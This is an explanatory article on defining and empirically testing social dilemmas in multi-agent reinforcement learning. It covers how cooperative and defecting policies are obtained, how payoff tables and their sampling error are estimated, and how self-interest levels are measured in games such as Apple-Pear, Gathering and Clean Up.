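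There is no longer any greed, because exploiting a retaliator earns no more reward than cooperating with it. The position was a Prisoner's Dilemma and now has only fear, so it fails Wang and colleagues' test but still passes Leibo and colleagues'. Both policies could reasonably count as cooperative, since two agents that follow either one leave each other's fruit alone.

Poorly trained policies can also give a misleading answer about whether a game is a social dilemma. Willis and colleagues tested Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in which players can eat red mushrooms that reward only themselves or green ones that reward everyone. Its designers appear to have built in a conflict between private and collective reward, but the game failed the test for a social dilemma because total reward was highest when one player defected. Agents also generally earned more reward with the policies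 labelled cooperative.

The supposedly selfish agents had missed a long-term benefit. Eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow, and an agent later gains when others eat those. Agents discovered this only when training began with a single player and added others gradually. The supposedly selfish agents were not trained this way, so the comparison was partly between better and worse learners. In another game, the same mistake could suggest a dilemma where none exists or hide a real one.

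Leibo and colleagues define a social dilemma by the game and two sets of policies together, not by the rules alone, so anyone who calls Apple-Pear a social dilemma should also say which policies they compared. That classification supports only limited conclusions about agents that behave in other ways.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's approach needs no labels because it defines cooperation as achieving the highest total reward. Researchers still have to find policies that do this, and training may not find them. Lerer and Peysakhovich defend maximizing the total in symmetric games like theirs, but say that other settings may call for a different goal, such as one that accounts for inequality.

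*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) also uses no labels and counts a Markov game as a social dilemma if its price of anarchy is above 1. The price of anarchy is usually defined as the highest possible social welfare divided by the social welfare of the worst equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt with plants, joint hunting yields 50 and the equilibrium in which both agents forage yields 4, so the ratio is 12.5 and the game counts as a social dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich reach the opposite conclusion because they consider whether any equilibrium is cooperative, not how bad the worst one is.

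The price of anarchy has problems too. It is 2 in the meeting game with the fountain and the gate, although the players' interests never conflict. In the simple model of the Coin Game, two defectors get a total of 0, so the ratio is undefined. Above all, researchers would have to find the worst equilibrium among all possible policies, which is rarely feasible on a large grid. Comparing two labelled policies is much easier, though the result depends on the labels.

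## How are the fully cooperative and fully defecting policies identified?

Most definitions of a social dilemma compare a cooperative policy with a defecting one, so researchers need a way to obtain both. They can write the policies by hand, sort learned policies by their behaviour, or train agents under conditions that should make them cooperative or selfish. Wang and colleagues train both policies by varying the weight given to each agent's reward.

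### Writing the policies by hand

On a small grid, a researcher can write each policy as a rule. A cooperative rule for the blue agent in Apple-Pear might be "take the shortest route to the apple that avoids the pear". Hand-written rules contain no training errors, but the researcher must already know the best way to cooperate.

In 2008, Munoz de Cote and Littman found that they didn't know the fully cooperative policies for one of their own games, a race to a shared goal that ends as soon as either player scores. They had expected two cooperators to use the more distant side goals, for a payoff of 88.3 each.

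Their algorithm found a better strategy, in which one player walks up to the central goal and waits beside it while the other walks to its side goal. Both then score on the same step. The waiting player makes one fewer move, and standing still isn't penalized, so it gets 89.3 while the other gets 88.3. If they swap roles each round, they average 88.8 each, compared with 46.5 for mutual defection.

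The improvement is only half a point, and the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. But a hand-written rule that treats any move towards the centre as defection would misclassify the waiting player, whose first move is the same as a defector's. The new scheme also requires the players to agree on their roles, because neither scores if both wait beside the centre.

The algorithm could find this scheme because it had no labels to follow. It plans for both players as if they were one, maximising w times the first player's payoff plus 1 − w times the second's, and repeats this for different values of w. In the layout named after Chicken, it found a similar scheme, in which the player that gets through the centre first waits beside the goal for the other, and each averages 83.6. When one player takes the centre and the other goes round, they get 88.3 and 43.7 respectively.

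### Setting a threshold on behaviour

A second method is to train agents first and then measure what they do. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues divide the number of times a player fires its beam by the time both players are in the game. They count only that time because a successful attacker has nobody to fire at for much of the game. If an attacker fires twice in five steps and removes its rival for the next 20, it has fired on 8% of all steps but on 40% of the steps when its rival was present.

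For Wolfpack, the measure is two minus the average number of wolves near the prey when it is captured. It is 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they always hunt alone. The two thresholds described earlier then separate cooperators from defectors. Yasir and colleagues use the same definition.

This method assumes that the measured behaviour reflects the harm a policy does. Beam use is an imperfect measure of harm, because a player with poor aim fires more often than an accurate one but removes its rival less often. A policy can also score low because it has few opportunities to defect. In Apple-Pear, the obvious measure is how often an agent takes its partner's favourite fruit. If a defector can reach that fruit first in only half of all episodes, a fully defecting policy will score only 50%.

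Policies with the same score may also behave differently. Leibo and colleagues' wolves learned two ways to hunt together, and both get a low score for hunting alone. But a wolf that waits by the prey may not work well with one that expects to meet elsewhere.

### Training in abundance or scarcity

To estimate their payoff tables, Leibo and colleagues classified policies as cooperators or defectors by the settings of the games they were trained in. In Gathering, cooperators were trained in games where apples reappeared quickly or players were removed only briefly, and defectors in games where apples were scarce and removals were long. In Wolfpack, cooperators were trained in games with a large bonus for joint captures and a large capture radius, and defectors in games where both were small.

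The method assumes that agents keep behaving as they did in training when they move to a different version of the game. This is plausible for agents that have stopped learning, but a cooperator trained where apples are plentiful may also be bad at finding scarce ones. Its low score against a defector would then be partly due to poor foraging.

In both games, agents defected more when they gave more weight to future rewards, and less when they learned from a larger store of past experience. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience helps a player dodge the beam more than it helps an attacker aim, and that it gives wolves more chance to learn to hunt together. Because these factors also affect defection, training in a scarce environment doesn't guarantee a strongly defecting policy.

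Wang and colleagues object that this method requires a thorough understanding of the game and permission to change its rules. Apple-Pear illustrates the first problem. A selfish agent trained with a movement penalty of 0.1 would skip long detours but, as shown earlier, still take its partner's fruit when it lay on the way, so the resulting policy would not be fully cooperative.

### Sorting examples from random play

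*Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar et al., 2020) introduces GameDistill, a method that extracts the two policies automatically. Two untrained agents first play at random, and the program saves the last three states whenever either agent receives a reward. A neural network then learns to predict from these sequences both agents' rewards and details specific to the game, such as the colour of the coin collected.

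The program sorts the sequences into two groups according to how the network represents them. A separate network for each group learns to predict the next action, which produces two policies. To find out which policy cooperated and which defected, Badjatiya and colleagues put a red agent alone on the board of the Coin Game. The agent took 8.4% of the blue coins with the cooperative policy and 99.4% with the defecting policy.

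The method needs no definition of cooperation in advance, but it assumes that there are exactly two kinds of behaviour and that they differ shortly before a reward. These assumptions suit the Coin Game, where taking the other player's coin immediately reduces that player's reward by 2. In Apple-Pear, the red agent's reward doesn't change when the blue agent takes a pear, so the harm wouldn't appear in the saved sequence. The network might still separate apples from pears, because they give the blue agent different rewards. But a policy learned only from sequences that end with a pear might go for pears and ignore apples, which isn't what a selfish blue agent would do.

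### Training on own reward or on the sum

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one pair of agents on their own rewards and another pair on the sum of both rewards. They ran both kinds of training 100 times for the Coin Game. The selfish agents learned to take every coin, while the agents trained on the sum learned to take only coins of their own colour. Nobody had to tell the agents that colour mattered, which is the main advantage over a hand-written rule.

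Agents that share a single reward have no conflict of interest, so one learner could in principle control both, and the usual guarantees for single-agent learning would apply. Those guarantees don't cover the large neural networks that researchers use in practice. For example, Yasir and colleagues' single learner often failed to find the joint hunt that would have earned the most reward.

Selfish learners may never settle on a policy, because each keeps adjusting to the other. If they do settle, the result depends on the learning method as well as the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich demonstrate this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents remember the previous round. The agents could use tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, or other policies that can sustain cooperation, but selfish training reliably produced cooperation only when the researchers changed the payoffs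 so that cooperating was each player's best move anyway.

Selfish training may therefore produce a policy that is not a best response, because another policy could earn more against the same partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that their defecting policy is a best response to itself for any number of steps, because they use it to calculate how long to punish a defector. If the assumption fails, they suggest training a separate agent against the punishing policy to find a better response.

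### Wang and colleagues' procedure

Wang and colleagues also vary how much of the partner's reward an agent receives, but in Apple-Pear the agent always receives some of it. Their procedure has four steps.

**1. Weight the rewards.** There are two versions. If the agents learn independently, agent 1 trains on

r<sub>1</sub> + a r<sub>2</sub>,

where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the two agents' rewards and a is a weight from 0 to 1. At a = 0 the agent is selfish, and at a = 1 it maximises the sum. If a single learner controls both agents, it trains on

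w<sub>1</sub> r<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> r<sub>2</sub>.

Wang and colleagues call both kinds of weight an "attitude", but raising a makes agent 1 more cooperative, while raising w<sub>1</sub> makes it more selfish.

**2. Train the agents.** Both versions use actor-critic learning, in which one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. When agents learn independently, each partner's policy keeps changing, so stored experience goes out of date. A joint learner avoids this by choosing both agents' moves. In Apple-Pear, each agent has four moves, so the joint learner chooses from 16 combinations.

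**3. The program separates the joint policy.** For each of blue's moves, it adds up the probabilities of the combinations that contain that move. If the joint policy gives probability 0.6 to "blue up, red left" and 0.3 to "blue up, red down", and no other likely combination has blue moving up, blue's own policy moves up with probability of about 0.9.

Wang and colleagues train only two policies for each agent, one cooperative and one defecting. They make the intermediate policies by averaging the action probabilities of these two.

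For Apple-Pear, they used the joint learner with these weights:

| Policy | Weight on agent 1's reward | Weight on agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperative policies** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Agent 1's defecting policy** | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **Agent 2's defecting policy** | 0.25 | 0.75 |

They avoided weights of 0 and 1 because an agent with a weight of 0 contributes nothing to the learner's reward. That agent would learn to avoid fruit, because collecting any would only leave less for the other agent. Its partner would then learn in an unrealistic game.

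For Gathering, the agents were trained independently, with a = 0 for defection and a = 0.5 for cooperation. Apples are worth the same to both players, so a joint learner with unequal weights might give every apple to the player with the higher weight.

Step 3 can lose information. *A Cordial Sync* (2020) gives the example of two agents playing rock-paper-scissors as a team. Their best joint policy is to choose the same move, with all three moves equally likely. If each agent keeps its own probabilities but chooses separately, they match only a third of the time. The loss is probably small in Apple-Pear, where each cooperator can head for its own fruit without matching its partner's moves. It would matter more in the 2008 race if the joint policy chose at random which player waits, because separate choices would give both players the same role half the time.

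### Why the weights produce cooperation and defection

The simple model of Apple-Pear shows why 0.5 and 0.75 lead to different behaviour. It assumes that moving carries no penalty and that the joint learner can send either fruit to either agent. The weight on agent 1's reward is w, and the weight on agent 2's is 1 − w. Agent 1 values the apple at 1 and the pear at v, while agent 2 values the pear at 1 and the apple at v.

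If agent 1 gets the pear, the learner's reward is wv. If agent 2 gets it, the reward is 1 − w. The learner therefore sends the pear to agent 1 when

wv > 1 − w, or w > 1/(1 + v).

With v = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. By the same reasoning, agent 1 gets the apple whenever w is above v/(1 + v), or one third. These are the rewards that the learner compares:

| Agent 1's weight | Apple to agent 1 | Apple to agent 2 | Pear to agent 1 | Pear to agent 2 | Best division |
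|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Each gets its favourite |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Each gets its favourite |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.3 | Agent 1 gets both |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | Agent 1 gets both |

The threshold is the same as the self-interest level calculated earlier for Apple-Pear, because sharing rewards gives them the same weights.

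For independent learners, the matching threshold is a = v. If agent 1 takes a pear that its partner would have collected, it gains v and its partner loses 1, which agent 1 counts as a loss of a. It therefore defects when a is below v, which is 0.5 in Apple-Pear. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 are equivalent to a = 1/3, so agent 1 defects with those weights.

In this model, behaviour changes suddenly at the threshold, so training at 0.6 gives the same policy as training at 0.5. Wang and colleagues, however, report that an agent's reward rose gradually as its weight increased. Movement costs could explain this. With a weight of 0.75 and a partner close to the pear, agent 1 should get the pear only if 0.75 × (0.5 − 0.01d) is more than about 0.25, where d is the number of extra steps. That limits the detour to 16 steps, compared with 50 for a purely selfish agent sure of getting the pear. The threshold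 therefore varies with the starting position, and the average reward over many positions changes smoothly.

The weight of 0.5 that Wang and colleagues used for cooperation in Gathering would be exactly at the threshold in Apple-Pear, and it may not prevent attacks in Gathering either. In the earlier illustration, a player can collect at most 20 apples in 100 steps, and an attack removes its rival for the whole period. If 24 apples grow, an attacker gains 8 and its rival loses 12. A learner with a = 0.5 counts that loss as 6, so it attacks even though the total falls by 4. It attacks whenever fewer than about 27 apples grow.

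Even a = 1 can fail when agents learn independently. Red loses 1 only if it would otherwise have reached the pear. If the probability of that is p, a blue agent trained on the sum should take the pear when v > p, that is, when p is below one half. Early in training, agents wander and often miss their fruit, so taking the pear is the right choice. If blue keeps reaching the pear first, red never learns to head for it, and p stays low. A joint learner can escape this more easily because it can change both agents' behaviour together.

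### Defectors that have never met

With weights of 0.75 for agent 1 and 0.25 for agent 2, the joint learner gets more reward when agent 1 collects both fruits. Agent 2 therefore learns to leave fruit to agent 1 unless collecting it would take agent 1 too far out of its way. Avoiding a weight of 0 reduces the idle-partner problem but doesn't remove it.

Each training run therefore produces one agent that takes fruit and one that gives way. Wang and colleagues keep the taker from one run and the taker from a second run with the weights reversed. These two defectors first play each other in testing, and neither has trained with a partner that fully competes for fruit.

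This could make a defector look weaker than it should. Another illustration is a row of nine cells, with the apple in cell 1, the blue agent in cell 2, the pear in cell 5 and the red agent in cell 9. The usual movement cost applies, and both agents move until the fruit is gone.

If red gives way, blue does best by taking the apple first and then the pear, which takes five steps instead of the seven needed in the reverse order. But a normal cooperative red agent reaches the pear in four steps, so a blue agent that has learned to take the apple first arrives too late and ends with 0.96, the same as if it had cooperated. If it had taken the pear first, it would have got both fruits and ended with 1.43. A test with the trained defector would therefore find no greed in this position, although a selfish agent could gain 0.47.

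How much a policy's performance depends on the partner it trained with varies by game. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents several times under identical conditions, then swapped partners between runs. In laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam, average reward fell by 34%, 63% and 72% on three maps. In a version of Gathering without the beam, it fell by only 0.3%, presumably because the agents didn't need to coordinate.

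Apple-Pear has no beam either, so it may be closer to the second case. But this is only partly reassuring, because Lanctot and colleagues swapped agents that had trained in the same way, whereas Wang and colleagues' defectors face a partner that is both unfamiliar and of a different kind. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) finds similar problems in Tag, where two chasers must catch a runner. Independently trained chasers scored well in training, but often relied on their partner to do the work and could become too dependent on its habits.

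To remedy this, Lanctot and colleagues train each agent against a mixture of earlier policies, which cut the losses in laser tag to between 5% and 15%. A defector for Apple-Pear could likewise train against both cooperators and other defectors. Finding a best response to a fixed partner policy is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, but it can still be difficult. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new agent against an expert defector in the Coin Game, the new agent learned slowly because the expert took the coins so quickly.

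However, researchers can't simply define defecting as playing a best response, because the best response is sometimes to cooperate, as it is against a cooperator in Stag Hunt and against a defector in Chicken. The definition works for a Prisoner's Dilemma, but to rely on that, researchers would have to assume the kind of game they are trying to identify.

Cooperative policies have a related gap because agents trained together at 0.5 and 0.5 rarely see a partner take the wrong fruit, except through random exploration early in training. A cooperator's response to defection may therefore be partly accidental. That response can determine whether a position has any greed, as the earlier comparison of retaliating and non-retaliating cooperators showed.

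### Mixing the two policies

Once they have both policies, Wang and colleagues make intermediate ones with the formula

π<sup>w</sup> = w π<sup>C</sup> + (1 − w) π<sup>D</sup>.

Here π<sup>C</sup> and π<sup>D</sup> are the action probabilities of the cooperative and defecting policies, and w is now the cooperation degree. If the cooperator would certainly move left and the defector right, an agent with a cooperation degree of 0.7 moves left with probability 0.7. Wang and colleagues use 11 values of w, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

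They mix policies because training many separate ones would take too much computing. The threshold is another reason to mix, because if weights between 1/2 and 2/3 all lead to the same behaviour, training at intermediate weights may not produce intermediate policies.

Wang and colleagues stress that the degrees only rank policies. A policy with degree 0.6 should be more cooperative than one with degree 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative. One reason is that the mixture applies at every step, so the same degree produces different behaviour in different positions. Suppose a defector would always move towards a pear and a cooperator would always move away from it. An agent with degree 0.5 goes straight to the pear with probability ½ if the pear is one step away, but only ⅛ if it is three steps away.

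Mixing can also make an agent inefficient. For example, the blue agent might be in a corridor with the apple three steps away on one side and the pear three steps away on the other, where the cooperator goes straight to the apple and the defector goes to the pear first. At degree 0.5, the agent moves left or right at random and takes nine steps on average to reach either fruit, assuming the other agent stays away. Either original policy would reach a fruit in three steps. An intermediate policy can therefore earn less than either of the policies it came from, and its low reward may have little to do with how cooperative it is.

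Alternatively, an agent could choose one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode and follow it throughout. An agent with degree 0.5 would then cooperate in half of its episodes, and its average reward against any fixed partner would be halfway between those of the two policies. However, no single episode would contain the partly cooperative behaviour that Wang and colleagues want their agents to recognise.

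### When the highest total is unfair

Training on the sum of the two agents' rewards gives equal weight to each agent's gains. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that this may not be the right goal when the agents are unequal.

Take the earlier version of Apple-Pear in which the blue agent's rewards triple. The sum is higher when blue takes both fruits, but two other common measures favour leaving the pear to red:

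| Outcome | Blue | Red | Sum | Smaller reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each takes its favourite** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Blue takes both** | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Maximising the sum of the players' rewards can select a plan that one player has no reason to accept. In Munoz de Cote and Littman's game with unequal starting positions, one plan gives the players 32.13 and 42.13, for a total of 74.26, and another gives them 85 and −10, for a total of 75. The second plan has the higher total, but the second player could guarantee itself 0 by standing still. Munoz de Cote and Littman instead maximise the smaller of the two players' gains over what each can guarantee itself. Their solution uses the second plan in about one round in ten and gives each player an average of 37.2.

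Cooperative agents can also fail with each other if they have different standards of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players each choose one of two options and get nothing if their choices differ. One option gives them 4 and 1, which has the higher sum, and the other gives them 2 each, which has the higher minimum. A shared coin toss between the two gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. An agent trained to maximize the sum and an agent trained to maximize the minimum would choose different options and get nothing, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

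Stastny and colleagues built the same disagreement into a version of the Coin Game. Total reward is highest if both players always collect a shared coin together, but one of them benefits more. Under a standard that also counts equality, the disadvantaged player can sometimes take a separate coin of its own. In their experiments, agents that punished defection also punished some of these fairness-based moves, because they classed them as defection.

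The proposed solution is for an agent to check whether its partner is following another acceptable standard before treating it as a defector. This improved cooperation between agents trained on different standards, but it also made them easier to exploit, because an agent willing to follow either standard ends up following whichever one its partner insists on.

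## How do experiments check that a game is a dilemma?

Once researchers have cooperative and defecting policies, they can play them against each other and average the rewards. These averages, R, P, S and T, form a two-by-two table called an empirical payoff matrix, and researchers can check whether they satisfy the social dilemma inequalities. The averages vary from one batch of episodes to the next, so a careful check also estimates their error.

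### From episodes to a payoff table

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Draw the policies.** Pick one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player.
2. **Play every pairing.** The pairings are two cooperators, two defectors, and a cooperator with a defector in each of the two possible seatings.
3. **Average the rewards.** Two cooperators' rewards give R, and two defectors' rewards give P. In a mixed pairing, the cooperator's reward gives S and the defector's gives T.
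4. **Test the inequalities.** For each one, subtract the smaller side from the larger and compare the difference with its sampling error.

Leibo and colleagues describe the first three steps. They play one episode of each pairing, draw new policies, and repeat until the averages stop changing. They don't describe a statistical test. An average can stop changing and still be slightly wrong, which matters when two payoffs are close.

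The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by the square root of the number of episodes. If two averages come from separate episodes and have standard errors a and b, their difference has a standard error of √(a² + b²). The range within about two standard errors of the measured difference is called a 95% interval, because it will contain the true difference in about 95% of such experiments.

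Testing the inequality 2R > T + S needs more care, because S and T can come from the same episodes. When one agent's gain is the other's loss, the errors in the estimates of S and T partly cancel in the sum. The simplest solution is to compare the total reward of two cooperators with the total reward of a cooperator and a defector.

### An example with invented numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, researchers play 100 episodes of each pairing in a symmetric game. The two mixed pairings are equivalent, so they count as one.

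| Payoff | Average reward | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| T | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| S | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| P | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Two cooperators average 1.80 in total, with a standard error of 0.03, and a mixed pair averages 1.65, with a standard error of 0.04. The tests then come out as follows:

| Inequality | Measured difference | 95% interval | Result |
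|---|---|---|---|
| R > P | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 | Holds |
| R > S | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.46 | Holds |
| 2R > T + S | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | Holds |
| T > R (greed) | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | Holds |
| P > S (fear) | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.18 | Undecided |

The game passes Leibo and colleagues' test, since greed alone is enough. But it could be a Prisoner's Dilemma (if P > S) or a game of Chicken (if P < S), so it's unclear whether it passes Wang and colleagues' test, which requires both greed and fear. Running sixteen times as many episodes would make the interval for P − S a quarter as wide. If the measured difference stayed at 0.05, the interval would run from 0.02 to 0.08, entirely above zero, and the fear condition (P > S) would be met.

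If the uncertainty comes from training, only more training runs can reduce it, and more episodes don't help. Suppose the researchers train five separate sets of policies and measure P − S almost exactly for each, getting 0.25, −0.10, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.10. The mean is again 0.05, but the 95% interval for the mean over training runs in general is −0.14 to 0.24.

### Gathering, Wolfpack and Stag Hunt

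Leibo and colleagues repeated their procedure for many settings of Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack produced all three classic types. Some settings of both games produced no dilemma, either because mutual cooperation gave no more reward than mutual defection or because there was neither greed nor fear.

The experimenters plot each setting as a point, with fear on the horizontal axis and greed on the vertical. Prisoner's Dilemmas are at the top right, games of Chicken at the top left and Stag Hunts at the bottom right. The experimenters don't report the payoffs or the sampling errors in them, so readers can't tell whether a point close to an axis is on the correct side. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the type assigned to any one setting.

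Yasir and colleagues do print their payoffs, averaged over 5,000 episodes. These are the results for the version of their Stag Hunt with fixed starting positions and a randomly moving stag:

| | Player 2 hunts | Player 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts** | 15.29, 15.26 | 0.49, 1.88 |
| **Player 1 forages** | 2.02, 0.24 | 1.98, 1.99 |

Yasir and colleagues give no sampling errors, but the rules of the game limit how large they can be. Each agent gets exactly one reward per episode, between −1 and 25, so the standard deviation is at most 13. Over 5,000 episodes, the standard error is then at most 0.18, and the 95% interval for a difference between two payoffs extends at most 0.51 either way. Fear (P − S) is well above that margin, at 1.49 for player 1 and 1.75 for player 2. Greed is absent because a player who deserts a hunting partner loses more than 13 in reward. The game is therefore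 a Stag Hunt for both players. The same reasoning applies to the other two versions they tested, where fear is at least 1.30.

Two perfect hunters would get 25 each under the rules, far more than the 15.3 in the table. Yasir and colleagues first trained their hunters in a version where plants gave no reward, then moved them to the original game, where they still didn't always complete a joint hunt. An empirical payoff matrix measures what particular policies earn, including their mistakes, so a better-trained pair of hunters would have a higher R.

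### Apple-Pear

Wang and colleagues checked Apple-Pear by playing each agent's 11 policies, one for each cooperation degree, against the other agent's 11, which makes 121 pairings. They played 200,000 episodes but don't make clear whether that is per pairing or in total. If it is the total, each pairing had about 1,650 episodes.

They present the results as grids of coloured cells, with one cell for each pairing, and describe two patterns that bear on the inequalities:

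- **When both agents become more cooperative, their total reward rises.** This means R > P.
- **When one agent becomes less cooperative and its partner doesn't change, that agent's own reward rises.** This means T > R if the partner cooperates and P > S if the partner defects.

R > S follows, because R > P and P > S. The remaining inequality, 2R > T + S, doesn't follow from either pattern, because it compares two cooperators with a mixed pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that the game satisfies their definition, but they don't discuss this inequality separately. They give no numerical values for R, P, S and T, and no sampling errors.

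We can roughly estimate the payoffs from the reward ranges mentioned earlier (0.67 to 0.97 for one agent and 1.49 to 1.74 for the pair), though this estimate isn't Wang and colleagues' own. It assumes that an agent earns least as a lone cooperator and most as a lone defector, and that the pair earns most when both fully cooperate and least when both fully defect. The payoffs are then roughly R = 0.87, T = 0.97, S = 0.67 and P = 0.75. Greed is about 0.10 and fear about 0.08, and 2R exceeds T + S by 0.10.

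Sampling error is unlikely to reverse these differences. If fruit doesn't reappear, an agent's reward for an episode must be between −1 and 1.5, so the standard deviation is at most 1.25. With 200,000 episodes per pairing, the margin of error on a difference would be less than 0.01. With 1,650 episodes, it could be as high as 0.09, but a more realistic standard deviation of 0.5 gives a margin of about 0.03.

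Differences between training runs are a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues made all 11 of an agent's policies by mixing the same two trained policies, so playing more episodes wouldn't show how much the payoffs would change if they trained those two again.

The 11 degrees provide some extra evidence. Wang and colleagues' definition requires only that one policy be more cooperative than the other, so any two different degrees can serve as the cooperator and the defector. That gives 55 possible payoff tables, and only one has to satisfy the inequalities. A steady trend across the grid also makes the result less likely to depend on an oddity of the two extreme policies.

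### People and language models

Researchers have also run this kind of check in five-player games, on people and on a language model. A two-by-two table can't cover five players, so these checks use Hughes and colleagues' definition, which compares the payoffs for cooperating and defecting as the number of cooperators changes.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), 120 people played Clean Up in groups of five. Players score by collecting apples in an orchard, but apples grow only if the nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning the river leaves a player less time to collect apples, while everyone benefits from the apples that grow as a result.

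The players weren't assigned roles. McKee and colleagues sorted them afterwards, using a method that looks for a natural break in the data. A player who cleaned on at least 76 of an episode's 2,000 steps counted as a cooperator, and everyone else counted as a defector. These are the average numbers of apples that a player collected:

| Condition | First average | Second average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
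| All cooperate > all defect | 372.2 | 109.6 | Holds |
| All cooperate > lone cooperator | 372.2 | 150.0 | Holds |
| Lone defector > all cooperate (greed) | 465.5 | 372.2 | Holds |
| All defect > lone cooperator (fear) | 109.6 | 150.0 | Fails |

McKee and colleagues tested each condition with a one-sided t-test. This gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no true difference. The p-value was below 0.0001 for the first three conditions and 1.00 for the fear condition.

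They then combined the results into one test. Either greed or fear is enough, so they merged those two p-values with Fisher's method, which tests whether at least one of several effects is real. The other conditions must all hold as well, so they took the largest of the three remaining p-values as the overall result. It was below 0.0001, so Clean Up passed.

As in Chicken, the fear condition does not hold, because a lone cleaner eats some of the apples its work produces and so does better than a player in a group where nobody cleans much.

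The t-tests treat the episodes as independent, although the same 24 groups played 14 episodes each. This probably doesn't change the result, because the differences are so large. A more serious problem is that people chose how much to clean, so groups with many cooperators may also have had better players. McKee and colleagues partly address this by comparing players within groups. For each step that players cleaned above their group's average, they collected about one apple fewer relative to the group's average. But when a group's average cleaning was one step higher, its members collected about 3.7 more apples each.

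In October 2026, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues) ran a similar check with GPT-6-Luna, a language model from OpenAI. The model controlled all five agents, with a separate prompt for each. Each cooperator was told that it cared about the whole group and would give up some of its own score to help, while each defector was told that it cared only about its own score. The prompts were otherwise the same, and no agent knew the others' roles.

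Guo and colleagues tested teams with zero to five cooperators in two games. In OpenHarvest, where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, defectors earned more than cooperators however many of their partners cooperated, so the game had both greed and fear. OpenCleanup, a version of Clean Up in which agents must also work out which tools remove which waste, had greed but no fear.

McKee and colleagues found the same result with human players, and they note that Hughes and colleagues had also found greed in Clean Up with trained agents. The three experiments obtained their cooperators in different ways, so their agreement is better evidence about the game than any one of them alone.

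Guo and colleagues' check is the less certain of the two five-player checks described here. They report no significance test and played only three episodes, of five trials each, for every number of cooperators. Each episode's map and hidden rules are also drawn from tens of millions of combinations, of which the check covers only three. Agents are labelled by what they were prompted to care about, so an agent prompted to help still counts as a cooperator even if it never learns to use the tools. In McKee and colleagues' study, a player had to do some cleaning to count as a cooperator.

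### Measuring how strong the conflict is

A game can pass all of these tests by a wide margin or a narrow one. The self-interest level of Willis and colleagues, mentioned earlier, measures how strong the conflict is. Suppose each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If G<sub>i</sub> is agent i's reward over an episode, it ends up with

s G<sub>i</sub> + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

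The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still does better by cooperating, whatever the others do. A high level means a weak conflict. The lowest possible value is 1/n, where each agent in effect maximises the total reward.

With two agents, it's easy to calculate from the payoff table. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if R > sT + (1 − s)S. Against a defector, it's better if sS + (1 − s)T > P. When T > S, these conditions become

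s < (R − S)/(T − S) and s < (T − P)/(T − S).

The self-interest level is the smaller of the two limits, provided it is more than one half. These are the results for the games whose payoffs appeared earlier:

| Game | Limit against a cooperator | Limit against a defector | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game, fine of 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Crossing to the far corner through a gate | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
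| Apple-Pear, simple model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Entering a gate | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Race to a shared goal | 0.94 | 0.495 | None |

The value for Apple-Pear matches the earlier calculation for a single fruit. The same reasoning works for a single coin in the Coin Game. Taking the partner's coin gives an agent 1 and leaves the owner 3 worse off, counting the lost coin, so the agent leaves it alone if s < 3(1 − s), or s < 3/4. Agents can keep more of their own reward in the Coin Game than in Apple-Pear and still cooperate, so its conflict is weaker.

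If the owner could never have reached the coin, it loses only the fine, and the limit in the Coin Game falls to two thirds. Apple-Pear has no fine, so sharing gives an agent no reason to leave fruit that the other agent could never have reached.

In the race to a shared goal, a cooperator and a defector earn 92.05 in total, slightly less than the 93 that two defectors earn, so even an agent that cared only about the total would defect against a defector. The race therefore has no self-interest level and does not meet Willis and colleagues' definition of a dilemma, although it has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

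In larger games, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training agents:

1. **Train selfish agents.** Training starts with one agent and adds others until the game is full. Each agent keeps all of its own reward.
2. **Introduce sharing.** The same agents continue training while s falls in stages, with 9,000 episodes at each stage. Starting from selfish behaviour makes this a demanding test of whether sharing leads to cooperation.
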